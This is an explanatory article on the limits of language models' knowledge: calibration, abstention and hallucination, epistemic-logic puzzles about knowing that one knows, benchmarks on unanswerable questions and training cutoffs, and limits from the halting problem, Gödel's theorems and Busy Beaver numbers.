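# What AI systems do not know: recognising gaps, unanswerable questions and facts that take time to learn

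## What it means for an AI system to know, and to know that it does not

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chat systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people ask them about medicine, law, history, bus times and their own tax returns. Many of the answers are right, but some are wrong and read exactly like the right ones. For some questions the best reply is "I don't know", because the system never learned the answer or because nobody knows it.

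To judge such a reply, we need some idea of what it means for an AI system to know something. Engineers have studied how neural networks store and retrieve facts. Philosophers have argued for much longer about whether people who know something also know that they know it, and whether people can tell when they don't know something.

### Where a model's answers come from

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, the model gives a probability to every possible next word (or piece of a word), and the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. This is repeated over trillions of words. If "Dante was born in Florence" appears often enough, in enough variants, the weights come to make "Florence" the likely continuation of "Dante was born in", and the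 model's knowledge of the fact consists entirely of that tendency. Early tests of factual memory measured this tendency directly. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one called LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences that researchers used to check how high a model ranked the missing word.

A model's weights can store only a limited amount of information. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) collects estimates of about 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 10 billion weights could hold about 2.5 gigabytes. The paper also cites an estimate that a model would need about 1,000 billion weights, and a hundred passes over the material, to memorise every fact in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) recounts how researchers traced the recall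 of particular facts to the network's "feed-forward" layers and used this to rewrite single facts without retraining the model.

A model can also answer from text in front of it. If a user pastes in a train timetable, the model can find the 8.15 to York without having learned it in training. Many systems now also have tools, such as a search engine or a database, whose results are added to that text. People can correct an outside source quickly, whereas correcting what the model has learned requires retraining it or editing its weights. An answer may look the same whichever source it came from, which is one reason to ask a system where it got its information.

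A model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured storage and recall separately in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and had it finish the sentence or answer a question. They counted the model as *knowing* the fact if, without the passage, it answered each of four differently worded questions correctly more than half the time. Two of the questions followed the direction of the original text and two reversed it. For example, someone who can say where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) should also be able to say which famous band first played at the Boardwalk.

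GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without "thinking" (intermediate working before the answer) they could not recall 25–33% of them. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but did not directly know. So a wrong answer doesn't show that the fact is absent, and a second, slower attempt is sometimes worthwhile. The 95–98% figure needs some care because developers very probably train on Wikipedia. It is weak evidence about whether models have stored the opening hours of a village shop or the contents of an unpublished contract.

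### Terms for answers and for their absence

A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in March cannot give the winner of a cup final that June from its weights, though it can look up the result if it has a search tool. The boundary is gradual because people keep writing about an event for years, so the training data contain less about the last months before the cutoff.

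*Confidence* is the probability that a system assigns to its answer being right. The system may state it in words ("I'm about 90% sure the museum is closed on Mondays"), or an engineer may read it from the model's internal probabilities. These probabilities partly reflect the choice of wording, since a model with no doubt about where Dante was born can still split its probability between "Florence" and "the city of Florence". Still, *Memory in Large Language Models* reports that higher confidence went with higher accuracy in the LAMA tests.

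*Calibration* is the match between a system's confidence and how often it is right. A system is well calibrated if, say, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. A system can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything, for example if it picks at random among four options, gives each pick 25% confidence and gets a quarter of them right.

*Abstention* means declining to answer. "I don't know your neighbour's birthday" is an abstention, and so is replying "Which pharmacy?" to the question "When does the pharmacy open?"

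A *hallucination* is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a model asked for a small restaurant's telephone number may give one that has the right area code and number of digits but belongs to someone else. This happens because the model can learn the format of telephone numbers from millions of examples in its training data, while the restaurant's own number may appear on only one or two web pages.

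### Having the answer, and knowing whether one has it

Having an answer, knowing that one has it, and knowing that one lacks it are three different abilities, though people often confuse them. Suppose a system answers 60 of 100 quiz questions correctly, and someone then asks it, question by question, whether it knew the answer. With the same quiz score of 60, it could say yes every time, which is right for its 60 correct answers but misses all 40 gaps, or no every time, which identifies every gap but is wrong about every correct answer.

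*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a test along these lines. A model answers a hard exam question, then says yes or no to whether it thinks it knows how to solve the problem. Its score is the share of questions on which it was right and said yes, or was wrong and said no. This measure is sensible but can mislead. A model that gets 95% of questions right and always says yes scores 95% without recognising a single gap, and one that gets everything wrong and always says no scores 100%. The score therefore means little unless it is reported with the model's accuracy.

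This was one of 15 tasks that Li and colleagues gave to 18 models, with a shortened set given to 36 people. The best model scored 66.8 overall, just above the average of 66.7 for engineers, the strongest human group, but most models scored well below people in what the benchmark labels metacognition and self-awareness. These results are suggestive but weak evidence about recognising gaps in particular. Of the four self-awareness tasks, the human comparison left out two because they make no sense for people, and on a third the researchers fixed the human score at 100% after a pilot. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

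### Why false belief defeats negative introspection

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, has exact versions of the last two abilities. In this logic, K*p* means "the agent knows that *p*", and is true when *p* holds in every possibility that the agent's information leaves open. The *KK thesis*, also called positive introspection, is that if you know *p*, you know that you know it (K*p* → KK*p*). *Negative introspection* is that if you do not know *p*, you know that you do not (¬K*p* → K¬K*p*).

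Negative introspection can look harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives an example in which Zoe can hear a yard but not see it. The hen there clucks all the time, and the dog, if there is one, never barks. Zoe knows that there is a hen, doesn't know whether there is a dog, and knows that she doesn't know. What she hears leaves both possibilities open, and she can consider each of them.

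Suppose a system firmly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, when the capital is Canberra. For a machine, "believes" need only mean that it gives this answer however the question is phrased and relies on it in further reasoning. The following argument applies the general form given in the textbook *Logic 2* to this case.

1. Only truths can be known, so the system does not know that Sydney is the capital.
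2. Negative introspection therefore requires it to know that it does not know this.
3. To know something one must at least believe it. So the system would have to believe "I do not know that Sydney is the capital".
4. But a system that firmly believes Sydney is the capital also takes itself to know it. If its beliefs are consistent, it does not at the same time believe that it does not know.
5. So it does not know, and does not know that it does not know. Negative introspection is false.

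The system would even agree that it does not know that Canberra is the capital, because it believes Canberra isn't. It would be right about its own ignorance, but saying so would not help anyone.

Negative introspection is a strong requirement. Suppose it holds, and an agent believes that it knows *p* but does not know *p*. By negative introspection, the agent knows that it does not know *p*, and so believes that it does not. It then believes both that it knows *p* and that it does not, which is impossible for an agent with consistent beliefs. Such an agent would therefore know everything it believed it knew, a result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Voorbraak. People who have been sure of something false are counterexamples to this conclusion.

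Computer scientists use negative introspection for idealised agents with a complete overview of their own information. A phone's contact list comes close to this ideal, because if a search for Anna finds nothing, the list has no entry for her. A language model has no such list to search. It completes "The capital of Australia is" by the same process whether it learned the right city or the wrong one in training. If it firmly holds the wrong one, nothing in the belief itself marks it as wrong, so the correction has to come from outside, from an atlas, a person or a search result.

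### Does knowing bring knowledge that one knows?

The KK thesis is easier to defend. Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book founded modern epistemic logic, accepted it but rejected negative introspection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, he reasoned from a demanding idea of knowledge, on which one knows *p* only when one's evidence is so strong that no further inquiry could give reason to give up *p*. Discovering that one does not know *p* would be such a reason, so the evidence must already rule that discovery out. Hintikka conceded that everyday knowledge may fall short of this standard.

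On a looser and more popular view, knowledge is roughly true belief from a reliable process. KK, the principle that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, then looks doubtful, because one can have a reliable process without any idea that it is reliable. A model that is dependable on European capitals but poor on provincial ones may have no idea that it is dependable on the European ones.

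Timothy Williamson has a more surprising argument, meant to work even against ideal reasoners. Dutant lays it out premise by premise in *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection*. Mr Magoo looks at a tree that is 100 inches tall, and he can judge heights only to within an inch. So if the tree is one inch taller than some height, he cannot know that it is not that height. Equivalently, if Magoo knows that the tree is not *i* inches tall, then it is not *i* + 1 inches tall either. Suppose he also knows that his eyesight has this margin for error.

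Magoo knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall. By KK, he knows that he knows it. From this and the margin he deduces, and so knows, that the tree is not 1 inch tall. By KK again, he knows that he knows *that*, so he can deduce that the tree is not 2 inches tall. Repeating this a hundred times leads to the conclusion that he knows the tree is not 100 inches tall. But the tree is 100 inches tall, and nobody can know a falsehood. Williamson therefore rejects KK. In his model, Magoo knows something only if it is true at every height within an inch of the real one. He knows that he knows it only if it is true within two inches, and each further layer of knowledge adds another inch. In *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, Williamson describes the same failure for someone looking at a clock face with one hand and no markings, and argues that it persists in more realistic models of the observer.

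Dutant rejects the margin in that form and ties it to Magoo's estimate. If Magoo *estimates* 100 inches, he cannot know that the tree is not 99. But if he estimates 101 when the tree is in fact 100, he can know that it is not 99, so the chain of inferences cannot start. *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle* objects to the repetition, arguing that Magoo may use his knowledge of the margin at most once after each look. Both replies block the argument against KK, but neither shows that KK is true.

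In *Transparency and the KK Principle*, Das and Salow argue that someone who knows something is in a position to know that she knows it. They start from how people find out what they know. Someone packing for a holiday wonders whether to take her address book. She goes through her friends, recalls an address for each, and concludes that she knows them all. She does this by thinking only about the addresses, not about her own mind. The rule she follows is "if *p*, believe that you know that *p*". When she starts from something she knows, this rule cannot lead her to a false belief, and Das and Salow argue that it can therefore give her knowledge that she knows. Their view also explains why it sounds odd to assert that it is raining while refusing to say whether one knows it.

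A person may know a friend's number only "in the fingers", so that they can dial it but cannot reason from it. They can have such knowledge without knowing that they have it. Models seem to have rather similar knowledge of facts that they can complete in the original passage but cannot produce when asked.

Whether or not this works as a defence of KK, the rule turns a mistaken belief into a mistaken claim to knowledge. Applied to "Sydney is the capital", it yields "I know that Sydney is the capital". So if a system answers "Are you sure?" merely by consulting the same belief again, its "yes" adds no information to the original answer. When KK fails, the system has needless doubt about a right answer, whereas a failure of negative introspection leaves it with no doubt about a wrong one.

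### Known and unknown unknowns

A *known unknown* is a gap that the system recognises, such as the dog in Zoe's yard, or today's price of tomatoes for a model without a search tool. An *unknown unknown* is a gap it does not recognise. Sometimes this is because the system has a false belief, as in the Sydney example. Other times the system never considers the question. For example, a traveller asks how to get to the airport by six, and the system plans a good route without considering that the airport might be closed. Standard epistemic logic leaves out cases like this because it begins with a fixed list of all the propositions at issue.

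A known unknown is known only as a question. Nobody can know "the pharmacy opens at nine, and I don't know that it does", because knowing the first half would make the second half false. But a system can know that it does not know *when* the pharmacy opens, and that is enough for it to look up the time or ring the pharmacy. With an unknown unknown, the system has no reason to do either, so the person reading the answer has to question it.

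That person does best to ask first whether anyone could know the answer. It may be missing because the facts don't exist yet, because no reasoner could reach them, or because the question itself is flawed. An exact figure for next year's exam pass rate, for example, deserves suspicion however well the system usually performs. If somebody could know, the next question is whether this system does. The relevant evidence includes its training cutoff, whether it looked anything up, and how well it does on similar questions with answers that can be checked. The third question is whether the system recognises when it does not know. Judging that requires a record of how it responds to questions it gets wrong, since its confidence this time may be misplaced, as in the Sydney example. Depending on those answers and on how serious a mistake would be, the person might accept the reply, check it, supply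 a missing detail, or wait until the fact exists.

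## Sorting the question: why is the answer missing?

The right response to a missing answer depends on why it is missing. A search can find a restaurant's telephone number but not the winner of the next World Cup. The five checks below cover the possible reasons in a fixed order. A person can apply them to a question before trusting the reply, and a developer can include them in a system's instructions.

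### Five checks in a fixed order

1. Is the question defective? It may contain a false premise ("When did Sweden adopt the euro?"), concern something that does not exist, or leave out a detail that the answer depends on. If so, correct the question or ask for the detail before going on.
2. Is the answer on record, or does some person know it? If so, look it up or ask that person.
3. Could the answer have changed, or first appeared, since the model's training cutoff? If so, only a recent source will do, however confident the model is.
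4. Does the answer depend on something that has not yet happened? If so, find out when it will happen. Until then people can offer forecasts, but nobody can report the fact.
5. Is there a proof that nobody can answer it? If so, stop looking and see whether a narrower question would do.

For some questions, none of the five checks applies. An unsolved problem in mathematics, for example, may not depend on any future event, and there may be no proof that rules out an answer. In that case, the answer is missing because nobody has worked it out yet.

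The check for defects comes first because the other checks make sense only if the question has one answer. The check on the cutoff comes before the check on the future because a model with old training data may treat last month's election as still to come. The check for a proof comes last because such proofs are rare and usually cover a whole class of questions, so they seldom settle the particular question asked.

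### Four questions, four outcomes

Suppose a user asks for the birthday of a bicycle repairer and gives her full name, trade and town. The question is sound, since she exists and was born on one day. (With only a common surname, it would fail the first check because it would fit dozens of people.) The second check is where the answer can be found, and here she knows the date and a civil registry has a record of it. The date will not have changed since the model's training cutoff. But it probably wasn't in the training data, so the user has to ask her or someone close to her.

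The second question is an arithmetic problem. Cinema tickets cost £12 for adults and £7 for children, and five people are going. What will they pay? The question fails the first check because the user has not said how many of the five are children, so the total could be any of six amounts from £35 to £60. A larger model or a web search would not supply the missing number, so the system should ask the user for it. Meanwhile, it can say that the bill is £60 less £5 for each child.

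For the third, a hospital gives a new drug to its first patient today, and someone asks how it affects the risk of a heart attack over ten years. Once they specify which patients they mean and what the drug is being compared with, the question is sound, but no record or person has the answer. A search is still worthwhile at the third check, because the model's training data may predate any mention of the drug and may leave out some short trials. But the question stops at the fourth check, because nobody will have taken the drug for ten years until ten years from now. Until then, doctors can only forecast the effect from similar drugs.

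The last user wants a method that can tell whether any given computer program will ever stop. The question is complete, but no record contains such a method and no future event will supply one. It fails the fifth check, because it has been proved that no method can do this for every program. The proof doesn't rule out answers about individual programs, such as one that prints "hello" and then ends. Running a program and waiting may not settle whether it stops. The drug study has a result after ten years, but a program still running after ten years might stop the next day or never.

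### Where the answer is, and why the model lacks it

The second check covers sources that differ a lot in price. Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Language Model*, divide information by what a model must do to get it:

- *Direct* knowledge comes straight from the weights, such as the capital of France.
- *Deliberative* knowledge also comes from the weights but needs intermediate working, as in a word problem about buying and selling video games.
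- *Documentary* knowledge is in texts outside the model, such as the latest official guidelines for coding acute bronchitis.
- *Institutional* knowledge is in people's heads and nobody has written it down, for example who in a company can best help to get a product idea approved.
- *Experimental* knowledge is in no document and no head, so someone has to run an experiment to get it.
- Everything else is *inaccessible*.

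The boundaries depend on the model. The symptoms of heart disease are documentary knowledge for a model trained on little medicine, and may be direct knowledge for one trained on a lot.

The bicycle repairer's birthday is a documentary question if the register is open to the public, and otherwise a question to ask people. The number of children going to the cinema is also a question to ask a person, in this case the user who wants the answer. The drug's ten-year effect is an experimental question, but the division seems too coarse here because it puts an experiment that takes an afternoon in the same class as one that takes a decade, and no amount of money can produce a ten-year result within days.

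Cooper and colleagues use the division to choose what to do next. Their method, which they tried on simulated medical diagnosis, scores each action by its expected information gain (how much it should reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis) minus a fixed weight times its cost. The system takes the action with the best score and repeats. It gives a diagnosis once the probability of the leading one passes a set threshold, and abstains if the budget runs out first. A web search for the drug's ten-year effect should score badly, since no page could contain the result. But a language model has to predict what each action would find, so if it wrongly predicts that a ten-year study exists, the system will run the search.

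*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses only two classes. *Data uncertainty* means that the question is ambiguous or lacks information, so it has no single objective answer. The system should then ask the user, as with the cinema sum. *Model uncertainty* means that the question has one answer but this model cannot reach it unaided. The system should then look for outside help, as with the birthday.

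Their test has over 3,500 questions. Some are answerable but hard, such as olympiad maths problems and factual questions that normally need a web search. Others are unanswerable, including maths problems with some of the information removed. The model reasons step by step and then either answers the question or responds "Data Uncertain" or "Model Uncertain". "Model Uncertain" is the correct label for any answerable question that the model fails, so each model has its own list of such questions. For each label, the researchers computed an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the model applies the label to most of the questions that deserve it and seldom to others.

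Most of the 18 models did reasonably well on data uncertainty but erratically on model uncertainty. On the factual questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 on data uncertainty and 29.0 on model uncertainty, while the small model Qwen3-8B, without thinking, scored 69.8 and 4.0. On the maths problems, thinking lowered the model-uncertainty score at all five sizes of Qwen3. The largest model's score fell from 84.8 to 0.0, while its accuracy rose only from 78.9% to 80.0%. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained hard to solve problems learn to treat every problem as solvable, and so attribute their failures to the question. That may be right for maths, but on the factual questions three of the five sizes improved with thinking. GPT-5 mini scored 89.5 on the maths problems with thinking on, so the loss is not inevitable.

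Two labels are too few to classify the drug question. "Model Uncertain" seems to fit because the question has one answer in principle, but that label would usually lead to a search for information that does not exist.

### How well models recognise a question with no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions and sorts the unanswerable ones into six groups: nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the model's training data may be out of date, the answer depends on personal opinion, the background lacks a needed fact, or the user's intention is unclear. One question with a missing fact asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. To make more questions like this, the researchers deleted everything before the final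 question in maths and science problems. A small language model judged whether each reply abstained, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people had labelled.

Results for the 20 models ranged from near perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to near zero on medical cases with details missing. Size made almost no difference, with Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion weights abstaining about equally well. Two models trained to write out long reasoning were on average 24% worse at abstaining than the ordinary models they came from, even in mathematics, and often made up the missing information. Their written reasoning frequently included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

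The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, and all the models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested date from 2024 or early 2025. When the researchers varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1, the results were mixed. Together with the uneven results from Ren and colleagues, this suggests that the harm to abstention comes from certain ways of training models rather than from reasoning itself.

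In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested how models answer questions about things that do not exist. They cut up real terms and names, recombined the parts, and discarded any result that appeared in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). This left 62,411 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". Six fairly small open models answered questions about all of them. The models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant.

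Other models were tested on smaller sets of the invented terms and names. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 2.8% of the questions about whether an invented term exists and 35.0% of those about what it means. But its failure rates were similar for invented names of events, works and places, at 29.3% for existence and 28.6% for meaning.

A low failure rate is not always a good sign, because the models that abstained most on inventions also tended to abstain more on real things. A few of the inventions also make some sense. For example, a doctor might reasonably explain "levamisole dermatitis" as a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole, but the scoring would count that as a hallucination. The most important result for the bicycle repairer is that models treated rare real things much as they treated invented ones. Across models and types of question, abstention on inventions correlated at 0.76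 with abstention on rare things but only 0.32 with abstention on common ones. Jung and Gonen also noticed that web search often helps commercial chat systems abstain, because it finds nothing, but they did not measure this.

If a question has something missing, the system also has to work out what to ask for. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, a study from the Zitnik Lab at Harvard, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built problems in which they knew exactly how many facts were missing. In one example, a player has to guess an animal that can swim, which could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Three more facts (whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers) are enough to tell all four apart, though knowing that it has gills would be enough to identify the shark.

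The researchers gave models logic puzzles and asked how many facts were missing, with options from none to four or "not sure". The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered "none" for only 0.6% of the incomplete puzzles. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model identified exactly the right two missing facts in more than 40% of cases, or the right three in more than 20%, and telling the models how many were missing helped only a little. When they could ask for one fact at a time, they often stopped asking too soon. They could solve the same puzzles when given all the facts, so poor reasoning did not cause these failures.

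Models almost always noticed the missing facts here but almost never did in the medical cases of AbstentionBench, probably because the questions were worded differently. Huang and colleagues asked how much was missing, which hints that something is, while Kirichenko and colleagues asked only for the answer. The questions about existence and meaning in Jung and Gonen's test differ in much the same way. If this explanation is right, it makes sense for a user to ask a separate question first ("Does this festival exist?", "Is anything missing here?") and then ask for the answer.

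There is little evidence yet on the newest models. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research papers. Each question had two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place, and both let the model abstain. With the right answer present, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained 0.2% of the time and ChatGPT Astra 63.0%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average. The rise was 11.1 points for Astra and 10.8 for Claude Fable 5.1. For the other six models, the rise could have been due to chance.

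So whether a model abstained depended far more on the model than on whether one of the options was right. Astra's 63% isn't necessarily a fault. The questions concern single findings in specialist papers, and a model that doesn't know the finding is right to abstain even when the correct answer is among the options. Astra also had the highest overall score of the eight models. Language models wrote and checked the questions, so some may contain errors.

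*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested slightly older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions that combine text and images. No set-up closed even half the gap to human experts, but the researchers estimated the experts' score from other results instead of measuring it.

### Mistakes about the cutoff and about today's date

The third and fourth checks depend on two dates, the model's training cutoff and today's. Models can be wrong about either.

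Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, compared what models know with what they claim to know. They used 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026, such as the inflation rate in June 2023. A model first picked a value from three or four options. In a separate question, it picked a value paired with a statement that it did or did not know that value. When measuring accuracy, the researchers excluded figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure, which put chance accuracy at about 27%.

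Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance on facts from after the middle of 2021, but it still claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023. Meta gives its cutoff as December 2023, so a user who relied on that date would trust the model for about two and a half years too long, at least on facts of this kind. GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff. But it claimed to know only 38% of the facts while getting 76% right, and it was right on 61% of those it said it did not know. These denials may have been sincere, because picking a share price out of four is easier than recalling it. A person could honestly deny knowing the price and still pick the right one.

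A language model has no clock, so unless a tool or supplied text gives it today's date, it has only its training data to go by. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to measure which year a model treats as the current one. The first was to ask the model directly. The second was to have it continue phrases such as "In 2019 there" and find the first year at which "is" or "will" became more probable than "was". In 13 models that had not yet been trained to chat, the year implied by the verbs was within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average.

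The researchers then told chat-trained models that it was a different year. This changed the year the models stated in 94.6% of attempts, but the year implied by their verbs in only 1.7%. So a model can give the right date when asked and still write about last year as if it were the future. These were fairly small open models completing short phrases, and nobody has shown how much the effect matters in ordinary conversation.

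In a well-known case from November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 without internet access a day before its release, and it kept answering that the year was still 2024. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* reports that news articles and screenshots of search results did not change its answer. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model corrected the date once it had web access.

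### What a sorting mistake costs

| What is really the case | What the system treats it as | What the mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| The number of children is missing | An ordinary sum | A total that uses a made-up number; for the dog's prednisone, possibly a harmful dose |
| The festival does not exist | A gap that a search can fill | A wasted search, and perhaps details of a real festival with a similar name |
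| Only the bicycle repairer and a closed register have her birthday | A fact on the web | The birthday of someone else with the same name |
| A rule changed after the cutoff | A settled fact | Confident advice that is out of date |
| The drug's ten-year result does not exist yet | A published result | A wasted search, and perhaps a one-year result presented as a ten-year one |
| An event has already happened | A future event | A forecast or a refusal where a quick search would have given the fact |
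| An engineer could show that this program stops | A question that a proof rules out | A needless "nobody can know", and perhaps a bug left in place |
| No method works for every program | A hard problem that needs more effort | Computing time and work on something that cannot succeed |

A needless search usually does little harm, but mistakes about the date can do more, as a few users of Google's models have found. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a newsletter writer reports that the model was correctly told the date was 18 November 2025, treated that date as being in the future, and edited a factual newsletter as if it were fiction. Another user reports in *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* that a coding assistant supplied made-up links as references. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future :-)*, a model mistook a correct 2026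 date in a log for a software bug. These are individual reports, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

Investors can make the opposite mistake and treat a fact the model already knows as one it has to predict. To test whether a model can predict markets, they often ask it to "predict" past prices as if it did not yet know them. Qian and colleagues tried this by telling GPT-5 to answer as of a date before each event. The share of answers in which it claimed to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. For events before its knowledge cutoff, 82% of the answers it labelled as predictions were right, while its accuracy on later events was 39%. An investor who tested it only on the earlier events would mistake its memory of the results for an ability to forecast.

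## Questions no reasoner can answer: limits from logic and computation

The fifth check is whether there is a proof that nobody can answer the question. The user who wanted a method for telling whether any given computer program will ever stop was asking for a solution to the *halting problem*, and there is a proof that no such method exists. The proof takes only a few steps, and several later results reuse its central trick.

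### Why no program can predict every program

A program can take any text as input, including another program's code or its own. A word counter, for example, can count the words in its own code. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual argument, which starts by supposing that someone has written a perfect predictor.

1. The predictor takes a program and an input, and always gives the right verdict on whether the program would stop on that input.
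2. A programmer uses the predictor as a part of a second program, which we can call Contrary. Contrary takes the text of any program and runs the predictor to find out whether that program would stop if its input were its own text.
3. If the verdict is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the verdict is "never stops", Contrary stops at once.
4. Now the programmer gives Contrary its own text. If the verdict is that Contrary stops on this input, it loops for ever. If the verdict is that it never stops, it stops.
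5. The verdict is wrong either way, so the predictor was not perfect. Since the argument works against any predictor, there is no perfect one.

The argument does not depend on speed, memory or programming language, so a better computer would not help. If a program stops, anyone who runs it for long enough will see it stop, so the difficulty lies with programs that never stop.

Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the paper never mentions halting, and that Turing's machines are designed to run for ever. Turing proved that no method can tell whether a machine will go on producing digits without end, which is a harder problem. Stephen Kleene published the halting argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.

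### Gödel's theorem and its conditions

Kurt Gödel had already found a related limit on proofs in 1931. It applies to a *formal system*, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a computer can check whether a text is a correct proof. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser improved it in 1936, is that if a formal system is consistent and contains a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, its language contains a statement that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

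All the conditions are needed:

- *Consistent* means that the system never proves both a statement and its negation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, an inconsistent system proves every statement, so it leaves nothing undecided, but its proofs are worthless.
- The system must contain some arithmetic, though lecture notes from the University of Birmingham describe the amount as surprisingly little. Some weaker systems, such as one that has addition but no multiplication, do settle every statement in their language.
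- A computer must be able to check the proofs. Someone could declare every truth of arithmetic an axiom and so leave nothing out, but then nobody could tell whether a given statement was an axiom.

The halting problem quickly shows why something like this must be true. Suppose that a system proves only truths and that, for every program and input, it proves either that the program stops or that it never does. A computer could then check all possible texts in order of length until it found one of these proofs. It could therefore predict whether any program stops on any input, which is impossible. So some program never stops, but the system cannot prove that it never stops. This argument assumes that the system proves only truths, whereas Gödel and Rosser needed only consistency.

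Gödel's second theorem says that a consistent system of this kind, with slightly more arithmetic, cannot prove its own consistency.

### Busy Beaver numbers

The Busy Beaver numbers, a sequence of whole numbers, give a concrete example of the limits these theorems describe, because mathematicians can prove the early values but not the later ones. The sequence is defined using *Turing machines*, simple computers that move along an endless tape of cells and write a 0 or a 1 in each. A machine has a fixed number of *states*. Each state specifies, for each symbol the machine may find, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The *Busy Beaver number* for *n* states, written S(*n*) or BB(*n*), is the largest number of steps that any *n*-state machine takes before stopping, counting only machines that do stop when started on a tape full of 0s.

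Anyone who knew S(*n*) could tell whether any *n*-state machine halts by running it for S(*n*) steps, since a machine still running after that will never stop. No program can solve the halting problem for all machines, so no program can compute S(*n*) for every *n*.

The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that the fifth is 47,176,870. Their collaboration, made up largely of volunteers without academic posts, had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever halts. General methods, each covering a large family of machines, settled most cases, but 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of the 13 behaves chaotically for more than 10<sup>51</sup> steps before it settles into an endless loop, so watching it run would not have revealed the pattern. The proof assistant Coq, a program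 that checks every step of a proof, verified the whole argument. In July 2026, volunteers finished translating the proof for a second checker, Lean, with help from Claude, according to BusyBeaverWiki's newsletter *TMBR* (2026).

Nobody knows the sixth Busy Beaver number, BB(6). Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that by 2022 researchers had shown it to have far more digits than the universe has atoms, and that they have since raised the lower limit enormously. To find the exact value, they must determine whether each six-state machine eventually halts. As of 30 October 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* counted 608 unsolved machines, treating equivalent machines as one.

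The best-known of them, Antihydra, can be described as a rule applied repeatedly to two numbers, which start at 0 and 4. If the second number, *n*, is even, add 2 to the first and replace the second by 3*n*/2 + 2. If it is odd, subtract 1 from the first and replace the second by (3*n* + 3)/2, unless the first is already 0, in which case the machine stops. The pairs run (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36) and so on. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, the first number grows by an average of 0.5 per step, so it will almost certainly never drop back to 0. Researchers therefore expect Antihydra to run for ever, but nobody has proved it.

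*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system at Google DeepMind that found exact rules of this sort for eleven six-state machines that nobody had documented before, and proved in Lean that the rules are correct. Nobody yet knows whether any of the eleven stops. John Conway proved in 1972 that no method can solve every puzzle in a broad family of similar number games, but his proof does not show that any particular one of these machines is unsolvable.

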